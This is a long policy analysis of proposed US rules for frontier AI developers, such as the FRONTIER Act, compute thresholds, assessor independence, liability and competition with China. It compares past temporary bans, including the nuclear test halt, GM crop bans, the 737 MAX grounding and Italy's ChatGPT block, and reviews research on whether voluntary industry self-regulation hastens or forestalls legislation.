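Lawmakers can largely protect small firms by exempting them. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June proposal covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties apply only above a much higher threshold. These rules would apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals, but not to a start-up with 20 employees. A threshold can still discourage a medium-sized company from growing past it, but that is a smaller problem than requiring every company to get a licence.

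The concern about assessors' independence is harder to dismiss. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own assessor, and most assessors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they had assessed, unless they committed wilful misconduct. An assessor that wanted to keep its client would have reason to be lenient. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual government study of assessors' independence, but it would be safer for an agency to assign assessors and pay them from a levy on developers.

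Companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation, as may have happened with the broader executive order that Trump abandoned in May. Without a law, each developer writes its own safety rules and can change them, which gives it more control over those rules than it would have under most captured regulators.

### Would the rules age too quickly?

An essay in Lawfare argues that many bills treat AI as a static technology and define it in ways that may not fit future models. Amodei accepts that this was a serious danger in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have forced companies to do useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He supported transparency laws first, so that lawmakers could use what they learned to write better rules later.

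Computing thresholds are especially likely to go out of date. Suppose engineers halve the operations needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill's summary says officials could raise the threshold but mentions no power to lower it. Congress might have to pass a new law to cover a smaller but equally dangerous model.

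Even apparently simple terms can take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled what counted as an incident that companies had to report.

Congress could reduce the problem by setting broad goals in the law and letting an agency update the technical details. It could also make the law expire after a few years unless Congress renews it. But giving an agency more discretion makes arbitrary decisions more likely, so the right to appeal becomes more important.

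Voluntary rules go out of date too, as Anthropic's thresholds did. The company could update them without a vote in Congress, but the same freedom let it drop its promise to pause.

### Would China gain?

Binding American rules would not apply to Chinese developers. If the rules slowed American companies, Chinese companies could catch up, and customers who could not get the best American models might switch to Chinese models with downloadable weights. The United States could then lose its lead and its influence over how people use the technology. InfoCom notes that Trump has used this argument for lighter rules.

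The effect on the American lead depends on how long the rules delay American developers. If a FRONTIER Act order stopped all progress at every leading American company for 135 days, or about 4.4 months, it would use up 37% of a 12-month lead or 74% of a 6-month lead. An order against one model would reduce the lead much less, because the developer could continue other work and its American rivals could keep going. A law that repeatedly blocked every company's best model would be a much greater risk.

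Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead over China so that it can develop AI more carefully. He would stop shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and make it harder to steal or copy American models. He also welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. These measures could give the United States more time, but they would work less well if Chinese developers learned to make better chips or needed fewer of them.

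Some politicians who raise the China argument are objecting to conflicting state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, warned against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Her concern is a reason to have one federal law rather than none. Chinese developers also must satisfy a regulator before they launch many public services.

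### Could lawsuits do the job instead?

Under liability law, people harmed by an AI model could sue its developer for damages. Supporters argue that this gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to predict every danger. The developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does, so it can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. Courts can apply general principles to new technology, and no agency has to approve each model in advance.

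Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a version of this approach. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a legal duty for developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. The bill would also require regular risk assessments, so even this proposal does not rely entirely on lawsuits.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why liability works badly when a company can't pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would gain from spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1.5 billion, and it would have too little reason to prevent the disaster.

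Victims may also struggle to prove which model helped an attacker, especially if the attacker used downloaded weights. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but insurers have limited funds too. Lawsuits are therefore much better suited to ordinary harms, such as faulty advice or a damaged computer system, than to catastrophes.

Congress can use both safety rules and legal liability. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that followed every safety rule could still face a lawsuit if its model hurt someone.

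## How governments have used temporary bans on other technologies

When officials think a technology is dangerous but have not decided how to regulate it, they sometimes ban it temporarily and write the rules during the ban. People who want a compulsory AI pause generally hope for this sequence. It has happened with other technologies, but governments have also let bans expire before finishing the rules, or kept extending bans because they never finished them.

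The table sorts eight well-known bans by how they ended.

| Outcome | Ban | What it stopped | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Nuclear tests by the US, UK and Soviet Union, 1958–61 | Test explosions | One year, renewable | 34 months |
| Replaced by lasting rules | Genetically modified (GM) crops in the EU, 1999–2004 | New approvals to grow or sell them | Until the EU had labelling and tracing rules | About 5 years |
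| Replaced by lasting rules | US deepwater drilling, 2010 | Drilling of new wells | 6 months | 4½ months |
| Replaced by lasting rules | US funding for some virus research, 2014–17 | Federal money for certain experiments | Until a new policy | 38 months |
| Replaced by lasting rules | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Flights | No set length | 20 months |
| Lifted after the company made changes | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Processing of Italian users' data | No set length | 4 weeks |
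| Extended repeatedly | GM crops in Switzerland, since 2005 | Commercial growing | 5 years | 25 years, if it ends in 2030 |
| Lapsed | Some cryptocurrency mining in New York, 2022–24 | New and renewed air permits | 2 years | 2 years |

### The nuclear test halt

The halt to nuclear tests is the closest parallel to a joint pause by AI developers, because three rivals stopped at about the same time without a treaty. They stopped largely because people feared radioactive fallout. The three countries exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping on its own, which pressured the others to follow.

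Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to assess whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. His *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) proposed that the halt could continue under a treaty, one year at a time, if inspections were working and disarmament was progressing.

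All three countries hurried to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union set off two more explosions after it. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it anyway. By the end of 1959 there was still no treaty or inspection system. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. For the last 20 months of the halt, the United States refrained from testing without any commitment to do so.

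Weapons research continued throughout the halt in nuclear testing. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how designers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, realised in June 1959 that some weapons already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive at a single point. They would normally have run a nuclear test to find out, but instead they proposed experiments with so little nuclear material that the energy released would be tiny. The government decided that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the halt, and Los Alamos carried out 35 of them underground. The largest released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

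The experiments confirmed the danger. For one weapon, Los Alamos happened to have fully tested a safer design before the halt, so engineers could modify the stockpile. For another, they could design a safe version but could not test whether it would perform properly, so the change had to wait until testing resumed. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country that relies on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a halt. Los Alamos had an interest in continued testing, but their example still shows how a ban on dangerous tests can delay the repair of dangerous equipment. Eisenhower's officials had to decide which experiments to allow, much as Anthropic must decide what counts as safety work during its waiting period.

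On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. President John F. Kennedy said in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that the Soviets had prepared in secret for many months, then set off more than 40 explosions in two months. The halt had covered explosions but not preparations, so other countries had nothing to detect until the first explosion.

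The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but Kennedy planned atmospheric tests for late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed. In the earlier model of two rivals, each side responds as soon as it notices a breach. In 1961 the United States noticed almost immediately but needed months to respond fully. Kennedy said it was impossible to keep first-rate scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. Los Alamos had found that less than a year into the halt, much of its testing expertise had moved to other work. An AI developer that had data, code and chips ready could similarly start a training run long before a rival that had reassigned its staff.

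The Soviet totals are also relevant to the overhang objection. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, lists 34 Soviet tests in 1958, none in the next two years, 59 in 1961 and 79 in 1962. The average from 1959 to 1962 was 34.5 a year, almost the same as the 1958 total. By this count, the halt postponed Soviet tests without reducing their number. However, the crises over Berlin and Cuba may explain some of the later surge, and the 1958 total included the rush before the deadline.

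The governments eventually agreed on a lasting rule, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union would accept at most two or three a year on its territory, while the United States at first wanted about 20 and later considered as few as five. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but underground testing became routine and weapons development continued. An AI treaty negotiated on the same terms might restrict releases, which are public, but not research inside companies.

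### Bans that gave way to new rules

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting a huge oil spill. At the end of May, less than six weeks later, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. It needed no new law because it already licensed offshore drilling and had the power to suspend it. A federal judge blocked the order in June because the department had not justified so broad a ban, and the department issued a new one in July with fuller reasons.

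According to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), the July order named three matters to settle during the pause: whether enough spill-response equipment was available while crews were still dealing with the BP spill, how to contain another blowout, and what had caused the explosion. Officials also wrote new rules on well construction, blowout preventers, emergency response and training. The department issued these rules on 30 September, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* by IADC, a drilling industry association. The department lifted the ban on 12 October, seven weeks early.

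The ban did not apply to wells that were already producing oil, which limited the economic losses. WBUR (2010) reported a government estimate that output would be 31,000 barrels a day lower in the last quarter of 2010 and about 82,000 lower in 2011. The same government study estimated that 8,000 to 12,000 jobs could be lost temporarily. Louisiana politicians complained that officials had done the study after the ban began. In the House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), staff accused the administration of making false assumptions about job losses when it imposed the ban. The delay continued after the ban officially ended, because companies then needed permits under the new rules. The department did not approve the first deepwater well of the kind it had suspended until the end of February 2011.

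The ban on the Boeing 737 MAX applied to one aircraft design from one company. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On 13 March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred the aircraft from flying. It lifted the order 20 months later, after regulators in several countries had reviewed Boeing's changes to the design, crew procedures and training (FlightGlobal, 2020). Boeing had rewritten the software that had repeatedly pushed down the noses of both aircraft before they crashed.

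The FAA also made sure that no one could fly the old design after the ban ended. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), a permanent directive would replace the emergency order for aircraft already registered in the United States. Airlines had to make the required repairs before flying those aircraft again. The agency signed the directive and the order ending the ban on the same day (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2020).

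The American pause on dangerous virus research lasted nearly twice as long. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus or other organism new abilities, sometimes making it more harmful or contagious to learn how a pandemic might start. The White House announced the pause in October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at government laboratories. The NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) stated that certain projects would receive no new federal money while officials assessed the risks and benefits. According to HHS, the US health department, the pause covered work that would make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful to mammals or easier for them to spread through the air. The government enforced the pause by withholding its own grants, so privately funded laboratories could continue.

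The funding pause on gain-of-function research affected 21 projects already under way, 10 of which later received exceptions, according to figures from the NIH's director in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The pause had no end date, but its stated goal was a new federal policy on such research. The NIH lifted it in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing risky proposals, according to the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The framework covered very little research. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists only four reviewed projects, two of which the pause had previously affected.

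In 2024 the government published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until they had done so. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. Officials may therefore not meet the condition for ending a pause on time, even when an order names the condition and sets a deadline.

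The EU's halt on GM crops took the longest of the four to produce rules and had the weakest legal basis. The EU had approved no new crop since October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would work to suspend new approvals until the EU adopted rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain (eu.dk, *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, 1999). Seven other countries promised a cautious approach. No law imposed the halt, and the British environment minister told Parliament that his government and several others doubted its legal justification (Hansard, 1999).

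The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that any moratorium existed, but the WTO panel disagreed in 2006. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product approvals the complainants identified, according to the US trade office's summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. American industry groups estimated that maize growers lost about $300 million a year in exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology*, though these groups had an interest in a high figure.

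The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and they applied from April 2004. The halt ended a month later, when the European Commission approved the import and sale of a GM sweetcorn after national ministers had failed to agree, as Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) reported. The five countries had publicly made such rules their condition from the start, so the Commission could argue that the reason for the halt had gone. Some countries kept their own bans, however, and the approval did not allow farmers to grow the crop.

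### A ban that kept going and one that ran out

In 2005, Swiss voters approved a ban on growing GM crops commercially that would expire after five years rather than when a condition was met. Before it expired, the government proposed an extension to gain time for research, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). In 2012, a national research programme reported that it had found no evidence of harm to health or the environment from the GM plants it studied. Parliament extended the ban again that year.

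Switzerland's parliament extended its ban on growing genetically modified crops for the fifth time in June 2025, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The ban now runs until the end of 2030. The government wants a separate law for newer breeding techniques. According to the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*, parliament had asked for a proposal by mid-2024, but the work was late. Swissinfo reported that the lower house voted 153 to 42 for the latest extension because the existing ban would otherwise expire before a replacement was ready.

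Each extension needed only a short amendment, while replacing the ban required agreement on a complicated law. The ban also caused little inconvenience, since Swiss shops could still sell approved GM food and scientists could still run field trials, so few people had a strong reason to press for its end. Opponents of an AI pause who worry that it would become permanent could cite Switzerland, although a ban on new frontier models would face much richer and more determined opposition.

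New York's ban on some cryptocurrency mining failed because it was too narrow. Some cryptocurrencies rely on "proof of work", in which computers compete to solve puzzles and the winner earns coins. This process, called mining, uses a lot of electricity, and a few mining companies had taken over old fossil-fuel power plants to supply it. In November 2022, New York stopped issuing and renewing air permits for such plants for two years, according to Fortune's *New York bans new crypto mining power plants—for now* (2022). The ban covered only plants that supplied miners directly, as Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) explains, so miners who bought power from the grid could keep expanding.

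Lawmakers also ordered the state's environment department to study the industry's effects by November 2023. The department still had not finished a month before the ban was due to expire in November 2024, according to *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the ban. The ban lapsed on schedule. A draft of the study appeared in May 2025, according to Blockchaining's *New York's Cryptocurrency Mining Moratorium Set a Template Others Are Watching*. Legislators therefore had to decide whether to extend the ban without the study they had ordered.

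### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's ban is the only one of the eight that concerned AI. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides the leak, the authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using so much personal data in training and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy.

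The order had no end date, but in April the authority published a list of demands with deadlines. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users their age. It made those changes and restored the service on 28 April. Other demands, including a system for verifying users' ages, had later deadlines. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over the same matters, and the company said it would appeal.

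Some people got around Italy's block on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined the work that programmers posted on GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading online restrictions rose. A country can therefore stop a company from openly offering an AI service, but it cannot easily stop determined people from using it.

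The authority got the changes it required within a month because OpenAI could make them quickly and wanted its customers back. None of the changes affected what the model could do. OpenAI's training and research took place elsewhere and continued, so the case is better evidence of a regulator's power over a product than of how to slow AI development.

### Stopping development, use or sale

Two of the eight bans applied directly to development. The halt on nuclear tests removed an essential step in designing new weapons, and the funding pause stopped some virus research. Both were partial, since weapons laboratories continued their other work and almost half of the affected virus projects got exceptions. Most of the other bans applied to use or sale. The drilling ban stopped companies from adding wells but let existing ones keep running, and New York's ban treated power plants in much the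 same way.

A ban on sale can still reduce development if it removes the reason to invest. Before running a field trial of a GM plant in the EU, a company or laboratory must notify the authorities. Lheureux and Menrad (2004) report in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* that these notifications fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. Field trials remained legal throughout. Lheureux and Menrad attribute the fall mainly to the halt on approvals, though European shoppers' dislike of GM food also played a part. There was no comparable decline in the United States. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* reported that 61% of private-sector respondents to a European Commission survey had cancelled GM research projects over four years.

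An AI release pause probably has a much weaker effect of this kind. A GM crop takes 8 to 12 years to develop and earns nothing until it is approved for sale. Unlike an unapproved maize plant, an unreleased AI model helps its developer design the next one. The developer can also keep selling older models and expects the pause to end within months. If a release pause lasted for years and covered most of the world's customers, investors would eventually have to reconsider, as they did with GM crops. No company's pause in 2026 came close to meeting both conditions.

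The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is an intermediate case. Boeing kept building the plane for ten months before suspending production, and by the end of the grounding it had about 450 finished aircraft it could not deliver, according to Business Traveler's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. Undelivered aircraft tie up money and parking space, so a ban on use eventually affects production, whereas an unreleased AI model costs almost nothing to store.

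A ban that allows development to continue can prevent only the harms that occur after release. The 737 MAX was dangerous when it carried passengers, so grounding it removed nearly all of the risk. A virus can escape from a laboratory during research, and a ban on sale would not prevent that. Frontier AI poses both kinds of danger, so a ban on release alone would leave the dangers of development in place.

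### Why the comparison may mislead

The eight cases are a poor sample because they are well known. People tend to remember bans that changed the law or ended in a crisis and forget those that expired quietly. Suppose half of all temporary bans lead to lasting rules, and people remember 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Then 80% of the remembered bans will have led to lasting rules. In the table, four of the eight bans did. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

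The bans may also get credit for rules that were coming anyway, because the public alarm that leads to a ban can also lead to regulation. In June 1999 the EU was already revising its law on GM organisms. The Interior Department had completed a safety report on offshore drilling before its six-month ban took effect, and its new rules also covered shallow water, which the ban did not. The accident might therefore have led to much the same rules without a ban. The ban's clearer effect was to prevent another deepwater blowout while officials wrote them.

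In seven of the eight cases, a government could enforce the halt, or at least withhold money or approval from anyone who wanted to carry on, so these cases are evidence about temporary regulation rather than companies' promises. The exception is the nuclear test halt, which the three governments adopted voluntarily. It lasted nearly three years, much longer than any AI pause of 2026, and then failed suddenly, but one case cannot show how often voluntary halts fail. Scientists and companies have also begun voluntary halts, such as the 1974 halt on some recombinant DNA experiments, but those raise different questions.

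AI also advances faster than the technologies in these earlier bans. The drilling rules took about five months after the explosion, even with an experienced agency and a fairly well-understood technology, and the virus policy took more than three years. If a company progressed at twice its earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it would make more than six years of progress at the old rate during a 38-month release pause.

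A training run is also much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which instruments can detect from far away, or a fleet of airliners, which nobody can operate secretly. Virus research is more like AI in this respect, and the US government controlled only the research it funded. Enforcing a training pause would require the checks on chips and staff access that AI developers have only begun to accept.

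Finally, a halt on frontier AI would have to involve more parties than these earlier bans did. The FAA dealt with one manufacturer. The test halt covered three governments, and France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb during it, in February 1960. An AI halt would have to include several American and several Chinese companies, or some of them would continue their work.

### Conditions, dates and agencies

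One feature of these bans that should still matter for AI is whether the ban specifies what has to happen before it ends. The EU's halt and the 2014 funding pause both ended soon after officials produced the rules or policy specified at the start. New York's law called for a study but allowed the ban to expire without it. Swiss voters set only an end date, and Parliament kept postponing it.

It also matters who can meet the condition for ending a ban. Boeing and OpenAI could do much of the necessary work themselves and lost money while they waited, so they had a strong reason to work quickly. Seed companies could only wait for EU lawmakers, who took five years. An AI pause that ended when a developer met a published safety standard would put the company in Boeing's position. If the pause ended only when Congress passed a law, the company's position would be closer to that of the seed companies,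 although it could lobby. Anthropic's November hold is similar to Boeing's case, except that Anthropic judges its own classifiers, whereas the FAA judged Boeing's repairs.

A ban can last for years if it ends only when a condition is met, or end too early if it has only an end date. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have both a condition and an end date, but the Secretary of Commerce could still renew an order repeatedly, as the Swiss Parliament did with its ban.

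The other feature is an agency that has the staff and legal power to write rules and is already working on them. The Interior Department and the FAA both fit this description, and both could make the new rules apply as soon as drilling or flying resumed. New York's environment department had to study the problem, but missed its deadline without consequence. In the United States, CAISI tests frontier models but cannot write binding rules for them. If American developers all stopped releasing models tomorrow, no federal agency could decide, as the FAA could, what they must fix before starting again.

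## Whether voluntary restraint hastens or delays law

AI companies' voluntary pauses may affect whether Congress gives a federal agency the power to decide what developers must fix before they release a frontier model. Voluntary action can weaken the demand for a law by making the problem look handled. It can also hasten a law by showing that a safeguard works and by giving the companies that pay for it a reason to want their rivals to pay too. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly in environmental policy, where companies have regulated themselves for decades.

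### The price of preventing a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how companies forestall a law. In the model, people who want a law must spend time and money campaigning for it, so they campaign only if the law would add enough to what companies already do. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by doing part of what the law would require.

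Suppose a pollution law would be worth 100 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily make changes worth just over 70, the law would add less than 30, and nobody would campaign. If a campaign cost only 10, companies would have to offer just over 90 to prevent it. Companies therefore offer more when their opponents are better organised. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in US data on toxic chemicals, where growing membership of conservation groups went with larger cuts in companies' releases. Group members may also pressure factories directly, so the threat of a new law may explain only part of the cuts.

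In the example, a law worth 100 minus a campaign costing 30 leaves 70, so the public does about as well without the law, provided the companies' changes last. A factory's new filters stay in place once the campaign is over, but an AI developer can end a pause or rewrite a policy, as Anthropic did in February. People would then have to campaign again, months or years later than they could have. They would also need to know roughly what a law was worth, which is very hard to judge for a danger such as losing control of AI.

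*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), by the economists Egorov and Harstad, presents a later model that adds boycotts and follows the contest over time. In the model, self-regulation saves the cost of administering rules but leads to delays. When no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to avoid official rules, which helps the companies.

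### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

These models assume that people want a law less once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). Their experiments measured how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped them reach activists.

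Malhotra explained in a Stanford GSB article (2019) that companies may go beyond what the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that burdensome regulation is unnecessary. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

Even a small effect could matter in a close vote. If 55% of people support a law and a voluntary programme changes the minds of one supporter in ten, support falls to 49.5%. But people in a survey experiment answer soon after reading about a programme, often without hearing from its critics. In real politics, a campaign group would point out the programme's weaknesses, and an accident might discredit it.

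Later research is mixed. In Switzerland, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer reached a similar conclusion to Malhotra's team in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021). But the two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* suggest that public support for a law can rise when companies announce that they are making the changes it would require. The announcement may alert people to a problem they had not thought needed regulation. The effect varied with people's political views.

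The disagreement may arise partly because a problem looks solved when a whole industry adopts a safeguard, but not when people can see that only one company has. If so, Anthropic's lone hold on new models in November should do less to weaken demand for a law than a pledge by all the leading developers would. None of these experiments tested an AI pause, which also differs from an ordinary environmental programme because the company is admitting that its own product may be dangerous. That admission could alarm people as much as the pause reassures them.

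### Responsible Care and the Clean Air Act

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation after its reputation collapsed. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies.

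*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how it worked. Six codes covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to warning neighbours about accidents, but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose by how much. Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

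Supporters hoped that companies would learn from one another and that executives would be embarrassed to lag behind. Critics expected polluters to join to improve their reputations and then do little. King and Lenox found that members were improving more slowly than non-members, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. They also warned that a code could act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones once every company has signed it.

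Responsible Care later improved. By 2002 the industry had added a compulsory security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and his colleagues then found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* They also found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by making the public less worried about chemical production. Investors may have expected fewer new rules as a result.

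But Congress still passed a law. It amended the Clean Air Act in November 1990, about a year after Responsible Care began. The new section 112(r) led to rules requiring companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen and carry out a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that Responsible Care had much in common with these requirements. The industry designed the programme while Congress was debating the amendments, so the industry may have influenced the law or just anticipated it.

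Nuclear power companies combined self-regulation with official enforcement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox note that the institute had twice shared its assessment with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute could be demanding because a government regulator with enforcement power backed it. The FRONTIER Act would give AI companies' outside assessors similar backing from the Commerce Secretary.

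### Why a company might want its rivals regulated

A company that has already adopted a costly safeguard can gain from a law that makes everyone adopt it. Suppose outside audits and constant monitoring cost a developer $1 billion a year. A law requiring both would cost that developer nothing extra, but a rival that had done neither would have to spend the full $1 billion. In a study of voluntary pollution cuts, Innes and Sam (2008) say a company may make such cuts partly to bring about tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs. Another possible motive they list is to deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards.

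The same company has less reason to support a law much stricter than its current practice. If the law required safeguards costing $3 billion, the company, which already spends $1 billion, would have to spend another $2 billion. It would still gain on its rival, which would have to spend the full $3 billion, but it might prefer the cheaper law. Voluntary action may therefore speed up a law while keeping its requirements modest.

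California's SB 53 turned the leading developers' voluntary practice of publishing safety frameworks into a legal duty. Legislators could see that the duty was practical because those companies already met it. But companies can still rewrite their frameworks, which was the main weakness of the voluntary version.

In 2026 both leading companies asked for federal rules. OpenAI's June blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That would mostly extend duties that OpenAI already had or expected to have. Anthropic's Amodei went further, calling the same month for "more serious and binding regulation" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). The waiting period he proposed in November was several times longer than Anthropic's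 own, so the company was not just asking Congress to copy its existing practices.

### Halts that researchers and companies began

Three earlier halts show what can happen after people stop work voluntarily and wait for rules.

| Halt | Who stopped | How long it lasted | What rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | About 7 months | US guidelines for federally funded research in 1976, but no federal statute |
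| Research on making H5N1 flu more contagious, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | About a year, after a planned 60 days | US funding policies in 2012 and 2013, but no federal statute |
| Police use of Amazon's face recognition, from 2020 | Amazon | Planned for a year, then extended without an end date | Some state and local laws, but no federal law during the planned year |

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first kind could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research,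 to set up a committee and consider guidelines.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories with protections matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The NIH turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter. A laboratory that broke them could lose its federal funding, but the guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money.

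Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to cover private research as well. Many scientists lobbied against them, arguing that the guidelines were enough and that the dangers now looked smaller than they had feared. Congress passed none of the bills. The biologists' halt hastened an enforceable rule for most academic laboratories, but opponents then used that rule to argue against a broader law. The opponents may have been right that a law was unnecessary, since recombinant DNA has not caused the disasters that people feared in 1974.

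The flu halt began after two research teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared the virus might escape or someone might copy the method. Thirty-nine researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 to give governments and scientists time to discuss the risks. The discussions took longer, and the researchers kept extending the pause.

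In March 2012 the US government issued a policy for reviewing federally funded research that someone could misuse, and in February 2013 it added criteria for funding this kind of H5N1 work. Researchers elsewhere had ended the pause in January, but those with American funding had to wait for the criteria. Despite these rules, the government imposed its own, wider funding pause in 2014.

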